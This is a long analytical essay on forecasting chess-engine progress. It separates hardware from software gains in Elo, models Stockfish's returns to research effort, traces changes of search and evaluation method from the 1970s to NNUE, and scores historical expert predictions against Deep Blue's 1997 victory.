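Each tenfold increase in search speed adds 242 rating points, with a standard error of 16. A program that searches 1,000 positions a second should have a rating of about 1804, and one that searches a million should have about 2530. Compute statistically accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings.

The study also found that ratings rose by 37.6 points a year and that compute grew by 38% a year, or a factor of 10^0.14. At 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, that growth accounts for 34 points a year, or 90% of the total, and leaves 3.7 for everything else. This appears to contradict Grace's estimate that software supplied about half.

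The calculation would give a similar answer even if better software had caused much of the gain. Suppose compute grows by a factor of 10^0.14 every year and each tenfold increase adds 120 rating points. Hardware then adds 16.8 points a year. Suppose better programming adds another 20.8, so that ratings rise by 37.6 points a year, as in the real data. A regression of rating on compute alone would give a slope of 37.6/0.14, or 269 points per tenfold increase, and compute would "explain" 100% of the variation even though it caused only 45% of the gain.

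This happens because the regression has no separate measure of software. When compute and software both improve steadily, programs that use more compute also tend to be newer and have better software, so the slope includes both effects.

Adding the year to the regression would not help much. By a rule of thumb in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), separating the effects of two inputs with a correlation of ρ is as hard as it would be with uncorrelated inputs and a sample only 1 − ρ² times as large. In Thompson's data, the year accounts for 88% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. If software improved steadily each year, 31 programs would separate its effect from that of compute about as well as four programs with uncorrelated dates and speeds.

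Thompson and colleagues base their claim that compute causes better play on experiments by engineers and on the large sums people paid for faster machines, not on the regression. The self-play matches confirm that more compute makes a chess program stronger, but they don't show how much of the historical improvement it caused. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from spending is weaker for chess after 1997, because the cost of the machines peaked with Deep Blue and then fell.

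Positions per second is also an imperfect measure of hardware. If a programmer makes the code run twice as fast on the same machine, the regression counts this as more compute. Better pruning may raise the rating without changing the number of positions per second. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second, for which the line predicts a rating of nearly 3090, well above Regan's estimates of 2850 and 2915. Stockfish 13 searched 78 million positions a second on Hippke's 2021 desktop. The line predicts a rating of about 2990, but the study rates it at 3547. The two ratings come from different pools, but the gap of more than 550 points is three times the line's typical error.

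### Testing the estimate

A standard way to remove a shared trend is to compare changes instead of levels. If compute drives ratings, a program with an unusually large increase in speed over the previous one should also have an unusually large rating gain. When Thompson and colleagues ran this check in a supplement, the estimated gain per tenfold increase in compute fell from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and changes in compute explained only 3% of the variation in rating changes.

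The estimate of 93 is itself uncertain. Its 95% range runs from slightly below zero to about 200, and the typical error is nearly 1,770 points, ten times as large as in the main regression. Mistakes in the recorded speeds would also pull the estimate towards zero. According to the study, the test is strict because programmers may need several years to make full use of a new machine. Still, the strong relationship in the main regression comes mostly from the long upward trend that compute and ratings share, which software could also explain.

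Recent ratings provide a more direct test. Thompson and colleagues expected progress in many fields to slow as the growth of computing power slowed. If software alone added only 3.7 points a year, an engine whose thinking time stayed fixed should have almost stopped improving. But on the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained 225 to 395 points, depending on the time limit, between version 11 in January 2020 and version 18 in January 2026, or 37 to 66 points a year. Even after the switch to NNUE, it gained 25 to 42 points a year.

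The study's conclusion contains a more defensible claim, that compute, "and implicitly the algorithm changes needed to harness it", accounts for half or more of all improvement. That may well be true of chess, but it no longer separates the effects of hardware and software. A forecaster who took the 88% as hardware's share would have wrongly expected a plateau in the 2020s.

### Research effort and Stockfish's efficiency

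Erdil and colleagues asked how much faster software improves when people put more work into it. Stockfish is a good case because its developers have measured it so often. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* explains that such frequent data on software progress is rare.

The study uses an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity:

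(1/A) × dA/dt = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

The left side is the growth rate of A, the engine's software efficiency. If A doubles, the engine needs half as much compute to play equally well. I is research effort, measured as the number of tests that developers complete each day on Fishtest, Stockfish's shared testing system. θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how much harder progress becomes as the engine improves, and λ describes how much additional effort speeds up progress.

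The study estimated β at 0.476 and λ at 0.392 from 255 measurements of Stockfish's strength between 2013 and 2024. Doubling the number of tests would therefore make efficiency grow 31% faster, while each doubling of efficiency slows its growth by 28% for the same number of tests. The model also allows for occasional large jumps, because the switch to NNUE in 2020 produced one.

The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, or r. If effort grows steadily, efficiency grows r times as fast in the long run. The estimate for Stockfish is 0.825, with a standard error of 0.15, so the 95% range is roughly 0.5 to 1.1. If the number of tests grew by 10% a year, efficiency would eventually grow by about 8% a year.

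A simpler method, dividing the annual growth rate of efficiency (55%) by that of tests (23%), gives a very different answer of 2.4. But this method is reliable only if both have already settled into steady growth, or if progress responds very strongly to effort. According to the fitted model, Stockfish was improving faster than its growth in testing could sustain.

The evidence that testing affected progress at all is statistically significant (p = 0.004) but modest. The study fitted one model with an effect of testing and one without it to the first 80% of the data, then compared their predictions for the rest. The later results were about 16 times as likely under the model with the effect. But cause and effect may partly run the other way, since people may run more tests when the engine seems ready for a breakthrough. The number of tests also doesn't measure the thought that went into each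 idea or anything Stockfish's developers learned from other engines.

### What happens if effort stops growing

If testing continues at a constant rate, the equation does not lead to a ceiling. A^β rises by the same amount every year, so efficiency keeps increasing but its growth rate falls. The study treats a gain of d Elo points as multiplying efficiency by e^(d/142.987), which lets us convert the result back into ratings. With a starting growth rate g, the total gain after t years is:

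Elo gain = (142.987/β) × ln(1 + β × g × t)

The next table uses the estimated β and the average growth rate of 0.55, or 79 Elo points a year. The table is only an illustration, because that average includes the jump from NNUE.

| Years of constant effort | Total gain | Yearly gain at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 79 |
| 5 | 251 | 34 |
| 10 | 386 | 22 |
| 20 | 550 | 13 |
| 40 | 733 | 7 |

If the amount of testing stays constant, the yearly gain halves in just under four years, but the engine still gains more in the second decade than in its first two years. If testing instead kept growing by 23% a year, the yearly gain would settle at about 27 points. Halving the number of tests would immediately slow progress by about a quarter. In this model, a pause in the growth of research effort therefore leads to a gradual slowdown that people could easily mistake for an approaching limit.

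### The trouble with a fixed conversion

The constant 142.987 means that each doubling of efficiency adds 99 Elo points, whatever the version of Stockfish. In *Useful data*, the Stockfish developers report nearly the same rate for one-minute games, 1.43 points for each 1% increase in speed, though they recommend this rule only for increases below about 5%. In ten-second games the figure is 2.10 points, equivalent to 146 points per doubling.

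The value of extra speed also changed as the engine improved. In very fast games from lopsided openings, a 20% difference in thinking time was worth 38 points to Stockfish 7 but only 25 to Stockfish 15. If a doubling is worth fewer points to later versions, using a fixed number of points per doubling understates their efficiency gains.

The matches between Stockfish 14 and Stockfish 17 show how large this error can be. The table compares the efficiency gain the constant implies with the extra thinking time Stockfish 14 needed to catch up.

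| Time per side | Openings | Stockfish 17's lead at equal time | Efficiency gain from the constant | Extra time Stockfish 14 needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | Ordinary | 108 points | 2.1 times | About 6 times |
| 10 seconds | Lopsided | 165 points | 3.2 times | About 6 times |
| 1 minute | Ordinary | 72 points | 1.6 times | About 16 times |
| 1 minute | Lopsided | 164 points | 3.1 times | About 16 times |

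The Stockfish team used the lower figure in its announcement, telling people who upgraded from version 14 that they could analyse games at least six times faster.

Stockfish's efficiency, measured by thinking time, shows little sign of growing more slowly. Hippke found a 32-fold gain in fast games between versions 3 and 13, or one doubling about every 19 months. The sixfold gain from version 14 to 17 took 38 months, or about 15 months per doubling. The two tests used different conditions, so this is weak evidence of a speed-up, but it suggests that Erdil and colleagues may have overestimated how quickly progress gets harder. Their model could still be roughly right about ratings, because each doubling of efficiency now adds fewer rating points.

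### One unit for all the estimates

We can convert the main figures to Elo per doubling. On a logarithmic scale, a doubling is 0.301 of a tenfold increase, so 242 points per tenfold becomes 73. The last column shows the hardware share each value would imply for the 37.6 points a year in Thompson's data, where compute doubled about every 2.15 years.

| Estimate | Elo per doubling | Implied hardware share |
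|---|---|---|
| Thompson and colleagues, changes between programs | 28 | 35% |
| Deep Blue team's planning rule, 200 points per tenfold | 60 | 74% |
| Forum figure quoted by Grace | 60 | 74% |
| Thompson and colleagues, main regression | 73 | 90% |
| Stockfish with eight times the thinking time | 73 | 90% |
| Levy and Newborn, 200 points per ply | 77 | 96% |
| Erdil and colleagues, conversion constant | 99 | 123% |

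A share of 123% is impossible unless software got worse, so at least one of these figures does not apply to the whole period, and most were never meant to. Erdil's constant describes small changes in speed for a modern engine in short games, and its closeness to Newborn's 100-point rule from 1978 is a coincidence. The agreement between Thompson's 73 and Stockfish's figure is also a coincidence, because Thompson's averages over six decades of changing programs and includes some of their software gains, while Stockfish's comes from one unchanged program.

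The gain from doubling compute also depends on how much compute a program already uses. Hippke's curve for Stockfish 8 fell from about 225 points per doubling to 24, a range that includes every value in the table. Thompson's straight line could only keep fitting if newer programs used their compute better than older ones would have used the same amount. A forecaster in 1997 who applied 73 points per doubling to an unchanged Deep Blue would probably have overestimated the gain from faster hardware. Applying the same figure to the whole field would have left out most of what programmers were about to contribute.

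## What development records show about changes of method

People who forecast that engines will plateau often assume that the current method is nearly exhausted and that nothing will replace it. Engine programmers have changed methods several times since the 1960s, and they left good records of what they tried and why. One change followed a stall in the early 1970s, but the later ones came while engines were still improving.

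### The stall of the early 1970s

Most early programs searched selectively. In each position, a routine called a plausible-move generator picked a handful of sensible-looking moves, and the program ignored the rest. A five-ply search ends in 3,125 positions with five moves per position, compared with 52.5 million if the program considers all 35 legal moves in a typical position. But the generator had to recognise good moves without searching them. If it includes the best move 95% of the time, it gets through five plies without a miss only 77% of the time. *From MiniMax to Manhattan* (Marsland and Björnsson, 1997) attributes the early programs' poor play to such misses.

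By 1973 progress had almost stopped. Richard Greenblatt's program Mac Hack had reached Class C, just below the median for tournament players, in the late 1960s. Hans Berliner, who later built Hitech, reported in his doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), that no program had held a higher rating since. He took this as a sign that the usual design was "near the limits of its exploitability".

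He also had an argument for why it should be, based on what he called the horizon effect. Suppose a program that searches five plies is about to lose a bishop. If it first offers a pawn that the opponent has to take, the loss of the bishop moves to the seventh ply, beyond the reach of the search. The program therefore gives up the pawn and then loses the bishop anyway. Berliner thought such errors limited any program with a maximum search depth, unless that depth was great enough for the search to nearly always see these effects through to their end. Without such depth, he wrote, a program would never play master chess, and probably not Class A chess either.

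Berliner wanted programs to search fewer positions and use more chess knowledge. His program, CAPS-II, generated moves for stated purposes, such as answering a particular threat. Each additional ply multiplied its work by only 1.5 to 3, and it regularly searched ten plies deep, while the best programs searched five. It solved some deep tactical problems but played complete games badly.

The stall ended because other programmers took the opposite approach, and they had started before Berliner finished his thesis. In 1973 David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University wrote Chess 4.0, which used full-width search, a method that considers every legal move down to a set depth. In their account, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Chess (Program)*, they had grown deeply dissatisfied with their plausible-move generator over the years, and a suggestion from Peter Frey prompted the change.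 They called the new method "ostensibly a more primitive algorithm". Alpha-beta pruning made it practical by reducing the number of final positions a five-ply search must examine, in the best case from 52.5 million to about 44,000.

In 1976, Slate and Atkin still thought their program played at about Class C level. That July they entered Chess 4.5, the version that had competed the previous year, in a human tournament, running it on a more powerful computer. Frey reports in *CHESS 4.5* that the program won all five games against opponents rated 1693 to 1784, which surprised Slate and Atkin. In February 1977 it won the Minnesota Open against stronger players. Belle, another full-width program, earned a master rating in 1983, nine years after Berliner's thesis.

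Berliner was right about the stall, and full-width search did not eliminate the horizon effect. Faster machines searched further ahead, so the errors it caused decided fewer games. His argument had allowed for this possibility, but he evidently did not expect it to happen.

A forecaster in 1974 could have taken full-width search more seriously. *The Technology Chess Program* (Gillogly, 1972) had described a simple full-width program that counted only material at the end of each line. Gillogly proposed it as a benchmark because it would keep improving as computers did, and Berliner listed the paper in his references. Nobody could have predicted from the 1968 to 1973 ratings when full-width programs would overtake selective ones, because most of the rated programs were selective.

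Selective search, the older method, also faded slowly. Chaos, one of the last selective programs, tied with Belle for first place in the 1980 world computer championship, then lost the playoff. Marsland's *A Short History of Computer Chess* (1990) calls Belle's playoff win perhaps the best evidence to that point that deeper search more than made up for a lack of knowledge. Cray Blitz also began as a selective program. Its developers switched methods when they got a faster computer, because the time saved by discarding moves was often not worth the risk.

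### Pruning brings selection back

By 1997 full-width search, too, looked mature. Marsland and Björnsson thought that each extra ply was worth less than the one before, and wrote that "further major improvements must come from additional chess knowledge". They expected researchers to spend less effort on search algorithms, but they also saw room for more selective search. The second expectation proved more accurate over the next twenty years.

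The most common pruning method at the time was the null move. In chess, moving is nearly always better than passing. So the engine tries passing, and searches the opponent's replies two plies less deeply than usual. If its position is still good enough for a cutoff after passing, a real move would almost certainly be good enough too, and the engine skips the rest of that branch. When each ply multiplies the work by six, the test takes about 1/36 as much computation as searching one real move to the usual depth. It fails in zugzwang, where every move makes the player's position worse. Zugzwang occurs mostly in endgames, so many programs switched the null move off there.

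Late move reductions, the other main advance, revive the idea of the plausible-move generator, but the engine still searches low-ranked moves briefly and returns to them in later rounds. Its mistakes are therefore usually temporary. In Regan's example, an engine that searches low-ranked moves to only half the normal depth may overlook a checkmate n plies away, but only until the main search reaches 2n plies.

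The saving from pruning grows with depth. In the forum thread *Full-width means never having to say you're sorry*, a poster who signed as Christophe argued that brute force was "definitely dead", because a selective search that wins at three or four plies wins by exponentially more at greater depths. Christophe was replying to a participant who had suggested that faster processors might bring full-width search back, which was a natural lesson to draw from the 1970s. Christophe turned out to be right. The Stockfish team reports a multiplier of about 1.5, which is at the bottom of the range Berliner achieved with CAPS-II, but modern engines reach it mainly through test searches that take little computation instead of by reasoning about threats.

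A forecaster in the early 1990s could have known about the null move, because the 1990 book that contains Marsland's history also has a chapter of experiments with it. The forecaster could also have worked out that the method would save more computation on faster machines. The gain in rating was much harder to predict, because it depended on how often engines would prune a move that mattered, and the only way to find that out was to play games.

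### Fishtest and gains of two points

In 2013, Stockfish's developers began testing proposed changes on Fishtest, which uses volunteers' computers. Most successful changes improve the engine very little on their own. Distinguishing a gain of two Elo points from no gain with 95% confidence takes about 35,000 games if 70% of them are drawn. At ten seconds a side plus a tenth of a second per move, a hobbyist with one processor core would need roughly 300 hours, or almost two weeks, to play them. The Stockfish team said in 2023 that Fishtest could use tens of thousands of cores. With 10,000 cores, the same games would take about two minutes.

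Fishtest plays fewer games by stopping each test as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *Stockfish NNUE (Sergio 1817) vs Stockfish 060820 (Sergio 1817) (32 Thread Test)* reproduces the record of a change tested in August 2020. The two hypotheses were that the change would lose half a point and that it would gain one and a half. The test would stop once the results favoured one hypothesis over the other by about 19 to 1. It ended after 3,168 games, of which the new version won 560, lost 400 and drew 2,208, for an estimated gain of 17.6 points. So few games were enough because the improvement was unusually large.

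The existing method was still working before Fishtest, though some people thought engines had stalled. The two strong players, whose claim Silver tested in 2014, believed that better programs had contributed nothing for ten years. On the fixed processor of the Computer Chess Index, Stockfish gained between 32 and 41 points a year, depending on the time limit, from version 8 in 2016 to version 11 in 2020. All of these versions scored positions with handwritten formulas.

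Progress that comes from many small gains is comparatively easy to extrapolate, because the failure of any one idea hardly affects the total. Erdil and colleagues found that Stockfish's efficiency rose fairly steadily from 2013 to 2024, apart from one jump. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend in 2019 would have been roughly right about the yearly gain but missed the jump, which came from a different line of research.

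### AlphaZero and Leela

AlphaZero, which Google's DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) explains the method. A neural network suggests moves, and a tree search examines them and usually finds a better one. The program plays games against itself using the moves chosen by the search, and trains the network on those games. A better network makes the next round of searches stronger, which produces better games to learn from. The network starts with random play and needs no human games.

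Volunteers built Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine based on the same principle, which appears on the rating lists as Lc0. The older design, which used hand-written evaluation, remained competitive. In July 2020, Chess for All Ages (2020) reported that Stockfish 11 had recently beaten Leela in the TCEC, a leading tournament for engines. Anyone who concluded from AlphaZero in 2017 that hand-written evaluation was finished would have been wrong about the next two and a half years of results.

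The general direction was foreseeable. AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, had used neural networks to beat top human players at Go in 2016. In 1997, Marsland and Björnsson had already asked for tools that would extract chess knowledge automatically from large databases. But they imagined programs that reused plans from past games, as people do, and they gave no reason to expect a breakthrough in any particular year. Forecasters could not have found such a reason in the ratings of conventional engines either, since those engines did not use any of the new method.

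### The jump of 2020

NNUE put a learned evaluation inside a conventional engine. Its network takes simple inputs, such as which piece stands on which square, and a typical move changes only a few of them. The engine therefore updates only the affected part of the calculation, which makes the network fast enough for an ordinary processor. According to Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation*, the developers trained the first networks on millions of positions that an engine had scored with a search of moderate depth. The network learned to estimate the result of such a search without running one.

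The new evaluation was still slower than the old formula and roughly halved the number of positions searched per second, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. At around 70 points per doubling of speed, this would have lowered Stockfish's rating by about 70 points, yet the new version came out about 90 points ahead. The better evaluation must have added something like 160 points before the loss of speed.

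The Computer Chess Index lets us compare the step with ordinary progress on the same processor. Its three time limits are 8, 60 and 144 seconds per side, plus a small increment for each move.

| | 8 seconds | 60 seconds | 144 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain, Stockfish 8 to 11 | 39 | 32 | 41 |
| Gain from Stockfish 11 to 12 | 168 | 105 | 90 |
| Years of earlier progress this equals | 4.3 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
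| Yearly gain, Stockfish 12 to 18 | 42 | 26 | 25 |

Versions 11 and 12 were less than eight months apart. Other improvements in that time would have added about 20 to 25 points at the earlier rate, so NNUE itself accounts for perhaps 143, 85 and 65 points. The engine gained steadily before the jump and kept gaining afterwards, though more slowly at the two longer time limits.

The jump may have been smaller in slower games because a deep search can replace some evaluation. If the old formula misjudges a weak king, a search that reaches the resulting attack will correct the error, and an engine with more time reaches more such attacks. Another reason is that slower games produce more draws, which narrow Elo gaps.

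Stockfish's own tests point towards draws. The developers ran the new evaluation against the old one twice, the second time with double the thinking time and eight processor threads instead of one.

| | 10 seconds, one thread | 20 seconds, eight threads |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Wins | 40% | 32% |
| Draws | 45% | 61% |
| Losses | 14% | 7% |
| Elo gain | 93 | 89 |
| Wins per loss | 2.8 | 4.8 |

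With more compute, the Elo gain fell slightly, but the new evaluation won more games for each one it lost. If deeper search had been making up for the old formula's faults, we would expect the ratio of wins to losses to fall. The Index shows a much steeper decline in Elo, from 168 to 90, and without its counts of wins and draws we can't tell whether draws explain all of that decline too.

The first warning of this jump came from shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, for which programmers had developed NNUE. According to a forum post of May 2020 quoted by Chess for All Ages, somebody had ported the shogi network to chess about a year earlier. By July, testers' results suggested that Stockfish with NNUE was stronger than Stockfish 11. Someone who followed those experiments could have predicted, a few weeks or months ahead, a large gain that Stockfish's ratings alone gave no reason to expect.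 Copeland, in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, called the addition of NNUE arguably the biggest development in computer chess since AlphaZero.

Stockfish's developers kept their old way of working after the engine adopted NNUE. The change that Fishtest measured at 17.6 points, made on the day of the adoption, limited the slower network to positions where material was fairly even. Developers then spent years refining the networks with the same kind of tests they had used on the old formulas.

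### Compute moved from play to training

Like the cross-era matches, a rating list with fixed hardware leaves out the compute that developers use to produce a program, so the whole NNUE jump counts as a software gain.

This hidden input has grown quickly, as the amount of training data shows. Developers trained the 2020 networks on millions of positions. For Stockfish 14, released the next year, they combined billions of positions scored by Leela with billions scored by Stockfish. The training system for Stockfish 18 handles more than 100 billion positions with Leela's scores. For Stockfish 19, the team used hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The amount of data therefore grew very roughly a hundred thousand times in six years.

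Scoring each position takes compute. If Leela needed a thousandth of a second per position, a hypothetical but reasonable figure, scoring 100 billion of them would keep one graphics card busy for about three years. Leela itself first had to be trained on huge numbers of self-play games. The resulting Stockfish network condenses some of that work into a file that a laptop can use. Stockfish's development also uses processor time that volunteers donate to Fishtest.

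Jones measured how far training compute can replace compute during play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. Jones trained about 200 networks of different sizes with AlphaZero's method, on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 versions during training. Most of the games used a search of 64 positions per move. On the 9×9 board, Jones then varied the search from 1 to 512 positions and looked for combinations of training and search that played equally well. Ten times as much training compute replaced about 15 times as much compute during play. A player that needed 64 positions per move could play as well with about four after ten times the training.

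Whether this trade saves compute overall depends on how much people use the program. Suppose that training takes T units of compute and that all the play over the program's lifetime takes P. Ten times the training changes the total from T + P to 10T + P/15, which is lower if P is more than about 9.6 times T. A program that only its author uses may never be played that much. Stockfish runs on a very large number of computers, so extra training can easily reduce the total, although the trade-off for chess and NNUE may be quite different from the one for Hex.

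More training compute also increased strength at a regular rate. In Hex, between near-random and near-perfect play, each tenfold increase added about 500 Elo points, or 150 per doubling, whatever the board size. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, found similar regularities in Connect Four and Pentago. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) points out that such a relationship lets a team calculate in advance how much compute it needs for a given strength. But the relationship applies only to a method that already exists, and no measurements of hand-written evaluation would have shown how much strength a trained network gains from more compute.

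Jones's training curves also show that a field can keep progressing after one system plateaus. Each network improved quickly for a while and then levelled off, however long its training continued. Larger networks levelled off later and at a higher level, so the best result kept rising with compute after the smaller networks had stopped improving. On these small boards the rise ended when the best networks reached perfect play. Jones confirmed this by playing them against MoHex, which plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Chess has no perfect opponent for full games, so its developers can't check in the same way how much improvement is left.

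## Expert forecasts checked against matches with humans

From the 1950s onwards, many experts predicted when a computer would beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue did so on 11 May 1997, so we can check their forecasts against that date. Some predicted a win decades too early, and others expected computers to stall below the champion's level. The most careful argument for a stall came in 2003, six years after Deep Blue's win.

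### Two ten-year forecasts

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet address in Pittsburgh, which he and Allen Newell published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Simon and Newell, who were among the founders of artificial intelligence, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, unless the rules barred it from competing.

Simon and Newell's evidence for their predictions, reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), was thin. One program could prove mathematical theorems, another had learned to tell two letters apart, and several could play rudimentary chess. Simon admitted that successful examples were "still very few", but he relied on the speed of research. The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once. In *Letter to the Editor---Reply*, Simon and Newell (1958) summarized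 his complaint as a charge that the predictions were incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist.

Deep Blue's win came 30 years after Simon's deadline. The next year, in an email exchange with Rapaport, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called his predictions a "highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That assessment is generous, since the wait was four times as long as he had forecast.

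The AI researcher John McCarthy made the other famous ten-year forecast at a party in Edinburgh in August 1968, just after David Levy, the Scottish chess champion, had beaten him in a casual game. McCarthy said that a program would beat Levy within ten years. Levy, who was earning £895 a year, offered to bet £500 that it wouldn't.

Accounts differ on who took the other side of Levy's bet. Regan names Newell, and the slides *Chess and Informatics* name McCarthy and Newell, with a stake of $1,000. Levy's own version is more credible, and he told it the same way in Levy and Newborn's *The Levy Bet* (1982) and the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006). He said McCarthy took half of the £500 and their host, the AI researcher Donald Michie, took the other half. Seymour Papert of MIT later joined for £250 and would have been happy to bet on five years. Ed Kozdrowicki, a chess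 programmer, added another £250, and Michie raised his own share by £250 in about 1974, bringing the total to £1,250.

Levy played the deciding match in Toronto in 1978 against Chess 4.7, the successor to the full-width program that had won the Minnesota Open. He made quiet moves whose point lay too far ahead for the program's search to reach. He nearly lost the first game but drew it, and after three games he led 2½–½. In the fourth he tried sharp tactical play to see what would happen, and the program beat him. He returned to quiet play in the fifth game and won it, taking the match 3½–1½. All the bettors paid except Kozdrowicki.

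McCarthy told Levy that he didn't mind losing the bet, because he had expected an intelligent program to win and the progress had come from brute force. Levy won a second bet, for five years, by beating Cray Blitz, but lost 4–0 to Deep Thought at the end of 1989, 11 years later than McCarthy had predicted.

### Experts disagree as the machines improve

Some experts in those years did not expect quick progress. In 1963 three Soviet grandmasters discussed on Moscow television whether the champion in 2000 would be a man or a machine. According to Winter's *Chess and Computers*, Yuri Averbakh thought machines would compete with masters and even grandmasters in about 35 years. Vasily Smyslov thought a machine could not outplay a person, just as a mechanical composer could not rival human imagination. David Bronstein expected separate championships for people and machines.

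In 1973 Levy went further than his bet, speculating that no program would earn the international master title before the end of the century. He also called an electronic world champion an idea for science fiction. Afflictor's *I Am Absolutely Sure That In Due Course A Computer Will Be* records that he had completely changed his mind within six years.

By 1984 the best programs played at master level. According to Creative Computing (1984), Belle had a rating of 2203, and both Belle and Cray Blitz had beaten players rated over 2300. The Computer History Museum's *Endgame* recounts that a panel of experts at that year's Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) conference still could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player. In 1986 Levy plotted programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985 and extended the line, which reached the world champion's level in 1994.

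In January 1988 a journalist asked Kasparov whether a computer could defeat a grandmaster before 2000, and he answered "No way" (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990). Deep Thought beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen later that year. In 1989 Kasparov told a French magazine that no machine would ever beat him, because programs lacked intuition and imagination.

Larsen's defeat persuaded others that a computer would soon be stronger than the world champion. Hans Berliner predicted this would happen within three years, according to the newspaper column *‘Deep Thought’ in chess*, or within four, according to Keene's *Computer slayer* (1989). Michie had backed the machines in 1968 but was now more cautious, and pointed out that they might still be vulnerable to Levy's style of play. In COMPUTE!'s *Deep Thought* (1990), Jim Adams of the ACM also predicted it would take four years. By then Berliner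 and his colleagues had published their sceptical projection for search without added knowledge.

The best evidence of what experts thought is a survey that Levy and Monty Newborn took at the 1989 computer championship. They asked 43 computer scientists and strong players when a program would defeat the world champion. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?*, a newsgroup thread (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), gives the mean answer as 2005, leaving out anyone who answered "never", and the median as about 2000. Feng-hsiung Hsu said 1994. Levy said 2014, 20 years later than his own graph had indicated.

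Robert Hyatt, who wrote Cray Blitz and Crafty, had predicted 2000. In the 1993 thread he moved his estimate to between 2010 and 2020, because he had spent a couple of years on one problem. An isolated passed pawn, which has no friendly pawns beside it and no enemy pawns in its way, wins some games and loses others. Hyatt could usually tell which, but his program could not search deep enough to do so. The problem was real, yet Deep Blue beat Kasparov four years later. Hyatt knew in detail what programs did badly, but he could not infer from that how much those weaknesses would matter once programs did everything else better.

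A panel at a major AI conference in 1991 was similarly divided. In Levinson, Hsu and colleagues' *The Current and Future Role of Chess in Artificial Intelligence* (1991), Jonathan Schaeffer wrote that conventional methods would be inadequate to beat the champion in a match "for a long time to come". He thought it was still easy to set up positions that a computer would not understand even if it ran a thousand times faster. Tony Marsland, reasoning from the expected growth in speed and memory, thought the champion would lose an informal game within ten years and a 12-game match within 25. David Wilkins gave no date. He saw little scientific interest in gaining the last few hundred rating points and recommended Go as a better research subject.

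### What Deep Blue's victory settled

Kasparov lost his first game against Deep Blue in 1996 but won the match 4–2. In the 1997 rematch, Deep Blue won two games, lost one and drew three (*Be Afraid*, Washington Examiner, 1997).

The second match settled the forecasts, but six games were too few to establish which player was stronger. Deep Blue's 3½–2½ win corresponds to a lead of 58 Elo points, with a 95% range from roughly 140 points below Kasparov to 310 above. In *The Meta-Science of Prediction in Computer Chess*, Levy (1997) concluded only that Deep Blue belonged among the world's top four, with Kasparov, Anatoly Karpov and Viswanathan Anand.

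The table compares the forecasts with what happened. "Too soon" means that the forecaster expected the machines to succeed earlier than they did.

| Date | Forecast | Basis | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1957 | Simon and Newell: world champion within 10 years | A few early problem-solving programs | 30 years too soon |
| 1963 | Averbakh: machines can compete with grandmasters in about 35 years | None recorded | About 10 years too late |
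| 1963 | Smyslov: never better than a person | Comparison with music | Wrong |
| 1968 | McCarthy and Michie: a program beats Levy by 1978 | Confidence in AI research | 11 years too soon |
| 1973 | Levy: no international master before 2000 | Probably his experience of the programs | Too late, as HiTech passed 2400 in 1988 |
| 1984 | ACM panel: no agreement on whether it would ever happen | Mixed opinions | No forecast to check |
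| 1986 | Levy's graph: champion's level in 1994 | Ratings from 1967 to 1985 | 3 years too soon |
| 1988 | Kasparov: no win over a grandmaster before 2000 | A player's judgement | Wrong within a year |
| 1989 | Berliner: stronger than the champion in 3 or 4 years | Deep Thought's progress | 4 or 5 years too soon |
| 1989 | Kasparov: never | Machines lack intuition | Wrong |
| 1989 | Survey of 43 experts: median about 2000 | Individual judgement | 3 years too late |
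| 1990 | Adams: world champion within 4 years | None recorded | 3 years too soon |
| 1991 | Schaeffer: not for a long time with existing methods | Positions that computers misjudged | Wrong, if six years is not a long time |
| 1991 | Marsland: a game by 2001, a match by 2016 | Expected growth in hardware | Right, though the match had 6 games, not 12 |
| 1993 | Hyatt: 2010 to 2020 | A problem in evaluation | 13 to 23 years too late |

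Five of these forecasts were too early, eight were either too late or "never," and one was right. In the 1993 thread, eight participants gave clear answers about a match or championship strength. Three of those answers were too early and five were too late. The exact ratio doesn't mean much, because people tend to remember and reprint the most striking predictions.

The forecasts that were a decade or more too early date from 1957 and 1968, when programs were still weak. From 1986 onwards, the optimists were only three to five years out, and the large errors came from sceptics. Chess players mostly underestimated the machines, while AI researchers mostly overestimated them, though Hyatt and Schaeffer were exceptions. Eleven years ahead, Levy's graph came within three years of the right date by simply extending past ratings. When he later relied on his judgement, his answer was much worse.

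### Sonas's argument of 2003

After Deep Blue retired, the top players faced commercial programs instead, and for several years neither side pulled ahead. *Man vs Machine* (Sonas, October 2003) argued that computers would not inevitably surpass the best humans, and that if they did, it might take many more years. Most readers would have concluded the opposite from a graph of computer ratings. The top rating on the SSDF list had passed 2600 four years earlier and 2800 that July, a level only two humans, Kasparov and Vladimir Kramnik, had reached.

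Sonas collected every slower game he could find between a program on state-of-the-art hardware and a player rated 2700 or more. He estimated that the best grandmasters had been about 300 rating points ahead of computers a decade earlier, enough to win a 100-game match by about 85 to 15. That lead had since disappeared, but the last seven matches, played over five years, had all been drawn.

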